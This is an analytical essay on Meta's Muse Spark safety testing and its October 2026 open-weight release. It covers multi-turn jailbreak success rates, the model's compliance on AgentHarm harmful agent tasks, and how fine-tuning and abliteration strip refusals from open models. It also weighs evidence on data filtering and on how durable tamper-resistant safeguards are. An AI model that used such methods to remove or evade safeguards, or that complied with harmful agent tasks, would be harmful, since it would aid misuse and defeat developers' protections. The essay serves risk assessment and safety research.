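At launch, Muse Spark was available only through Meta's own products, and Fortune (2026) called it an in-house tool "at least for the moment". Meta's test results suggest that publishing the weights would have been risky. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) describes chemistry and biology tests on which the model did well without safeguards. Meta could not rule out that a public release would materially help someone carry out an attack, so it rated the model "high risk" in that area. After adding safeguards, it rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and released Muse Spark in its Meta AI assistant.

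The safeguards were refusals on dangerous topics, a system to detect and deter people who persistently try to misuse the model, and long-term monitoring for possible attackers. A downloaded copy would have only the refusals, and someone could remove those with further training.

Muse Spark refused or safely answered 98.0% of requests on BioTIER, a test about biological weapons, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for GPT-5.4. But Meta ran this test on the deployed system, which can include protections outside the weights, so the weights alone may score lower.

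The refusals were weaker against persistent attacks. When another language model attacked Muse Spark over several turns and adapted to its answers, 44.6% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 31.7% for Opus 4.6 and 37.6% for GPT-5.4. An outside team of human testers also found a few working jailbreaks, most of which Meta fixed in Meta AI before launch.

Meta also tested Muse Spark as an agent with access to tools. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful multi-step tasks, it complied 26.0% of the time, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.4 and 8.2% for Opus 4.6. Most of Meta's agent tests covered attackers who could use connected third-party tools. Meta AI did not allow such tools at the time, so Meta treated these tests as a baseline for the future. Anyone who downloads an open model can connect it to any tool, so for an open release the results would apply immediately.

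The case for publishing Muse Spark would have looked much stronger based on marginal risk than on the model's absolute rating. Meta later ran six of the same biology and chemistry tests on Kimi K3, the large Chinese open model it used as a comparison for Muse Glimmer.

| Test | Muse Spark (April 2026) | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MBCT (molecular biology) | 54.4% | 58.9% |
| HPCT (human pathogens) | 55.7% | 59.6% |
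| VCT (virology) | 49.7% | 48.0% |
| WMDP (hazardous biology) | 88.4% | 89.1% |
| WMDP (hazardous chemistry) | 85.6% | 84.2% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 87.3% | 81.9% |

The averages are 70.2% and 70.3%. Meta published the two sets of scores months apart and may have used different settings, so small differences mean little. Still, if Muse Spark without safeguards was high risk, Kimi K3, whose weights were already public, probably was too. A developer that considers only marginal risk could release Muse Spark's weights on this evidence, while one that applies a fixed threshold would have to keep them closed or find a safeguard that survives modification.

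Meta's tests of specific obstacles to an attack had similar results. On the chemical obstacles, Muse Spark scored 66.7% and the best of three unnamed open models scored 53.3%. On the biological ones, the same open model scored 56.3% and Muse Spark scored 50.0%. Both scored 92.0% on carrying out an operation. The other two open models scored far lower. So at least one open model was already close to Muse Spark in April, but an attacker would have had to know which one to choose.

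### What Meta promised to do before opening a model

Meta published a new version of its safety framework on the day it launched Muse Spark. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) explains that the framework applies whether Meta releases a model's weights, offers access through an API or keeps the model closed.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is far more explicit about retraining than the 2025 version, which mentioned fine-tuning only as a safeguard. If Meta is considering releasing a model's weights, it now says it "will" use "domain-specific capability training" to estimate the most the model could do. This is a firm commitment to something close to OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning. Meta also promises to match its safeguard tests to the type of release. It will test closed models against people who can send prompts through an API, and open-weight models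 also against people who can change the model's behaviour through further training.

The commitment on capability training tests how dangerous a copy could become, while the commitment on opponents tests whether Meta's protections still work once someone attacks the weights. A model could do well on the first test and badly on the second if its refusals are easy to remove but it has little dangerous knowledge. OpenAI made this case for gpt-oss. A model rated high before safeguards has to pass the second test, because its safety depends on the protections.

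Meta's example of an acceptable safeguard is hard to apply to open weights. On BioTIER, Meta wants a model above the moderate level to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of requests, and at least 40% under each attack in a typical set. If an attack lowers the refusal rate to exactly 40% and each attempt is independent, someone who tries three times has about a 94% chance of getting at least one answer. On a hosted service, repeated attempts may alert the provider, which is part of why a 40% refusal rate can be useful there. The provider can't see attempts on downloaded weights, and retraining can lower the refusal rate further, as OpenAI showed by getting gpt-oss's close to zero. Meta wrote that it may raise the threshold where the type of release increases the risk, but gave no figure for open weights.

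The rules for hacking are more precise. Meta first gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. A model that solves fewer than 75% in every category is rated moderate or lower. Any other model is rated high until Meta has tested it on realistic attacks, such as breaking into a network of several machines with ordinary defences. For open weights, Meta must also fine-tune the model to draw out more ability.

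Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the challenges in CyBench, a public benchmark, on a single attempt. With ten attempts it would have solved more, probably enough to require the realistic tests. It scored 0.0% on CyScenarioBench, a harder test with ten scenarios, and Meta rated its cybersecurity risk moderate or lower because its abilities fell far short of what a serious attack would require. These results are for the first version as Meta released it. Meta has since improved the model's programming ability, which is useful for hacking, so an open release would need new results.

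Meta also changed its baseline. Under the 2025 framework, the control group in an uplift study could use existing AI models. The new framework covers outcomes that people cannot achieve with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI", and its cyberattack scenarios use a similar comparison. If Meta applies this wording consistently, it can't approve a dangerous model just because Kimi K3 is already available. Meta still compares each new model with a group of similar models, which it calls a reference class, but mainly to anticipate risks and put results in context.

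Meta also promised to publish a report with each release and to update it promptly if circumstances change. Meta's example is moving a model from closed deployment to open release.

### What Meta changed for Muse Spark Open

Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by Meta engineers, explains that the model builds on the August version and that Meta gave it additional safety training to make it "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails".

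This is a sensible change. In April, Meta's filters and monitoring could catch what Muse Spark's refusals missed, but they can't do that for the open version. Someone who runs it unchanged, perhaps a small company without a safety team, probably gets a model that refuses harmful requests more reliably and may also resist jailbreaks better.

Meta's engineers said the safety training was meant to prevent misuse of the standalone model, run without guardrails, but did not claim that it survives fine-tuning. In the same post, they announced that TorchTitan, a free tool for training large models, already supported supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for Muse Spark Open, and said they were "excited to see how far the PyTorch community can take it". Developers want open weights in large part because good training tools are available, but someone could use the same tools to remove the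 model's refusals.

The model's size makes it somewhat harder to modify. At two bytes per weight, its 816 billion parameters take up about 1.6 terabytes, so just holding them in memory requires 21 chips with 80 GB each, before any training starts. Few individuals own that much hardware, but many companies and universities can rent it, and any of them could publish an altered copy.

Meta reported that Muse Spark Open showed "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and met the thresholds that Meta's framework requires for release. In April, it had described the safeguards of the closed Muse Spark in almost the same words. Meta did not mention tests of retrained copies in the October announcement. It referred readers to the model card for detailed results and to a full evaluation report that would be "available soon".

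The timing is a weakness because Meta can't withdraw the weights if the full report reveals problems. Meta handled a smaller step more formally when it gave outside developers API access to Muse Spark 1.1, including the ability to connect tools. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers this wider access and includes tests in the framework's areas of catastrophic risk.

Meta called the rules it applied in October the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". If they contain the same commitments as the April framework, Meta should have trained a copy of the model to have dangerous capabilities and tested whether the model's safeguards survive retraining. The results would be the most important evidence about the release, because they would show how a model family that started at high risk came to qualify for it.

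There are several possible explanations. Meta gave the April rating because it could not rule out a danger, and better tests may have shown that the rating was too cautious. The new safety training may be unusually hard to remove. Or Meta may have tested the safeguards mainly with prompts, in which case the later rating is weak evidence about the risk from modified copies. A loss of ability is less likely, since Meta found that version 1.1 improved on the original in several fields.

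Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder closed doesn't help settle this. TechCentral.ie reports that Alexandr Wang cited both performance and security as reasons for holding back the most advanced models, so outsiders can't tell how much concern about misuse influenced the decision.

### How easily people remove trained behaviour

A 2026 project suggests that behaviour a developer adds late in training is easy to remove. Nous Research, an AI lab in Texas, retrained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to stop it giving answers that follow Chinese state messaging, much as Perplexity had done with R1. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors* reports that, by the lab's own measure, propaganda fell from 22% of answers to 1%, and that the model kept its ability to carry out tasks.

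Nous used about 52.8 million tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter per token. At that rate, training a model with 27 billion parameters would take one H100 chip about six hours at 40% of its top speed. Preparing good examples would have cost much more than the computing. Nous concluded that the values in any open model are "only ever one fine-tune away".

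That is too strong a conclusion to draw from one model and one kind of behaviour. Alibaba had no obvious reason to make its political training hard to undo, and a developer who tried to might do better. But Nous's explanation is that Alibaba applied the training late and thinly, and that could also be true of ordinary refusal training, which developers add after the model has learned nearly everything it knows.

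The other project, a start-up called Abliteration, sells a version of GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). The Taiwanese report appeared in September, the month after the Chinese developer Z.ai released the weights. Abliteration claims that its version keeps the original's reasoning and programming abilities, and it markets the model for offensive hacking work and for testing other AI systems. It kept a few limits, including on text about child sexual abuse and self-harm.

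Security staff are a legitimate market for this, as Hugging Face's use of an earlier GLM model in July showed. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that American companies were selling dangerous capabilities without oversight. 商傳媒 notes that the US government's voluntary safety checks for new models did not cover open-source ones.

Abliteration's product, like the thousands of altered models already on public sites, mainly changes which attacker release arguments should assume. OpenAI assumed an attacker with skill, data and millions of dollars, but Abliteration's customers need none of these to get a model without most of its refusals. A developer who publishes a capable model should therefore expect an altered copy to be available within weeks.

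### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is appealing because removing a model's refusals won't reveal something it never learned. An attacker would have to obtain the missing material and train the model on it, which takes more effort than removing refusals.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that filtering training data works. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. For some, they first used a multi-stage automatic filter to remove text related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, and no worse on unrelated subjects.

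The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps.

By the same rule of thumb, training a model of this size on 300 million tokens would take one H100 about nine hours. Nous used a similar amount of computing and changed the behaviour it was targeting almost completely, while the attack on the filtered models still fell short. The models and tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but the results are consistent with the idea that absent knowledge is harder to restore than suppressed behaviour. The strongest attack was also modest compared with what OpenAI's assumed attacker could do. That attacker could use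 thousands of times as much computing, though finding enough good text on the subject would be harder than paying for chips.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss seems to contradict this. The company roughly halved some of the biology data in the model's training, yet gpt-oss's biology scores were in line with those of o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability. If filtering works so well, gpt-oss should have scored noticeably lower.

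Both results can be right, because O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a subject, while OpenAI reduced the amount of some material. Suppose a fact appears in 20 documents. If a developer deletes half of all documents at random, the chance of losing all 20 is about one in a million, so the deletion mostly reduces repetition and the model can still learn the fact. If a filter catches 99% of the relevant documents, the chance of losing all 20 is about 82%.

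*Deep Ignorance* compared versions of the same model trained with and without filtering, so the filter was the likely cause of any difference between them. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a model that differed in more than filtering, so a filter that lowered biology scores by a few points could go unnoticed if gpt-oss was slightly better for some other reason. OpenAI's result is therefore good evidence that its own mild filtering had no large effect, but weak evidence about stricter filtering.

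The tests also measured different abilities. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. OpenAI's fine-tuned model had a web browser, so it could look up facts it didn't remember. Many of OpenAI's questions also required working out why an experiment had failed, which a model may be able to do using general biology that no reasonable filter would remove.

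This limits what filtering can do for a model like Muse Spark Open, which Meta trained to browse the web and carry out long tasks. The results in *Deep Ignorance* also may not hold for Muse Spark Open because it has almost 120 times as many parameters as the models in that paper. A larger model may be able to fill gaps by reasoning from related material, or relearn a subject from fewer examples. Testing this properly would mean training two very large models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered, which would cost far more than any fine-tuning study.

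Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing hacking. A model needs much of the same knowledge to attack software as to write and repair it, so a company that sells a programming model can't leave that knowledge out. Filtering is better suited to biological weapons because the most dangerous material is a small part of biology, although vaccine researchers would still lose some useful help.

A developer has to filter data before the main training, so it can't add this protection later. Meta wrote in April that its protections start with filtering the data a model learns from, but it didn't specify which subjects it removes. Even with this filtering, the original Muse Spark reached a high rating before Meta applied its other safeguards. Muse Spark Open has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3, according to PyTorch, so Meta evidently did not train a separate base on more strictly filtered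 data for the open release. Meta added the extra protection after training the base model, at the stage where safeguards have been easiest to remove.

### Testing whether a safeguard lasts

Some safeguards are added after the main training, and researchers have tried to make them more durable. In one common approach, the developer simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so the simulated attack fails. If this worked, a developer could protect a finished model without retraining it from scratch.

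Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) examined such claims in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They repeated the tests behind two published defences and found the results fragile. A defence that had seemed to hold could fail without any clever new attack, after changes as small as a different random order for the training examples or a slightly different version of the fine-tuning program.

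Chance alone can make a safeguard look better than it is. If fine-tuning defeats a safeguard in 20% of runs, depending on the random order of the data, a developer who tests once has an 80% chance of seeing it hold. An attacker who tries ten times has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, and only needs to keep the copy that worked. So a developer should report the worst of many runs as well as the average.

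Developers also have to choose their tests before attackers see the defence and choose a method. Qi and colleagues recommended that developers limit their claims to specific attacks they have tested thoroughly. By that standard, Meta's claim that Muse Spark Open better resists misuse without guardrails is reasonably specific, and the company's results could support it. Meta's engineers also called the model "a top open source choice for safety", a much broader claim that would need evidence from retraining to support it for modified copies.

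A safeguard that delays an attacker can still be worth having. If removing it takes a month of skilled work instead of an afternoon, fewer people will manage it, and defenders get time to prepare. But abliteration shows how quickly this benefit can shrink, because once someone publishes a model with the safeguard removed, everyone else can download it.

Casper and colleagues listed 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, covering training data, training methods, evaluation, deployment and tracking models after release. Stephen Casper and Kyle O'Brien worked on both this list and *Deep Ignorance*, so some of the people most hopeful about filtering also acknowledge how much is still unknown.

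Meta is in a good position to work on some of these problems because it has Muse Spark Open's weights from before and after the extra safety training. It could fine-tune copies of both in the same ways, using many random data orders, and record how much fine-tuning it takes to remove the refusals from each. If the copies with extra safety training take much more, that training adds real tamper resistance. If both take about the same amount, the extra safety training helps only people who don't modify the weights. Meta could publish the comparison without releasing the altered copies or the data it used to make them.
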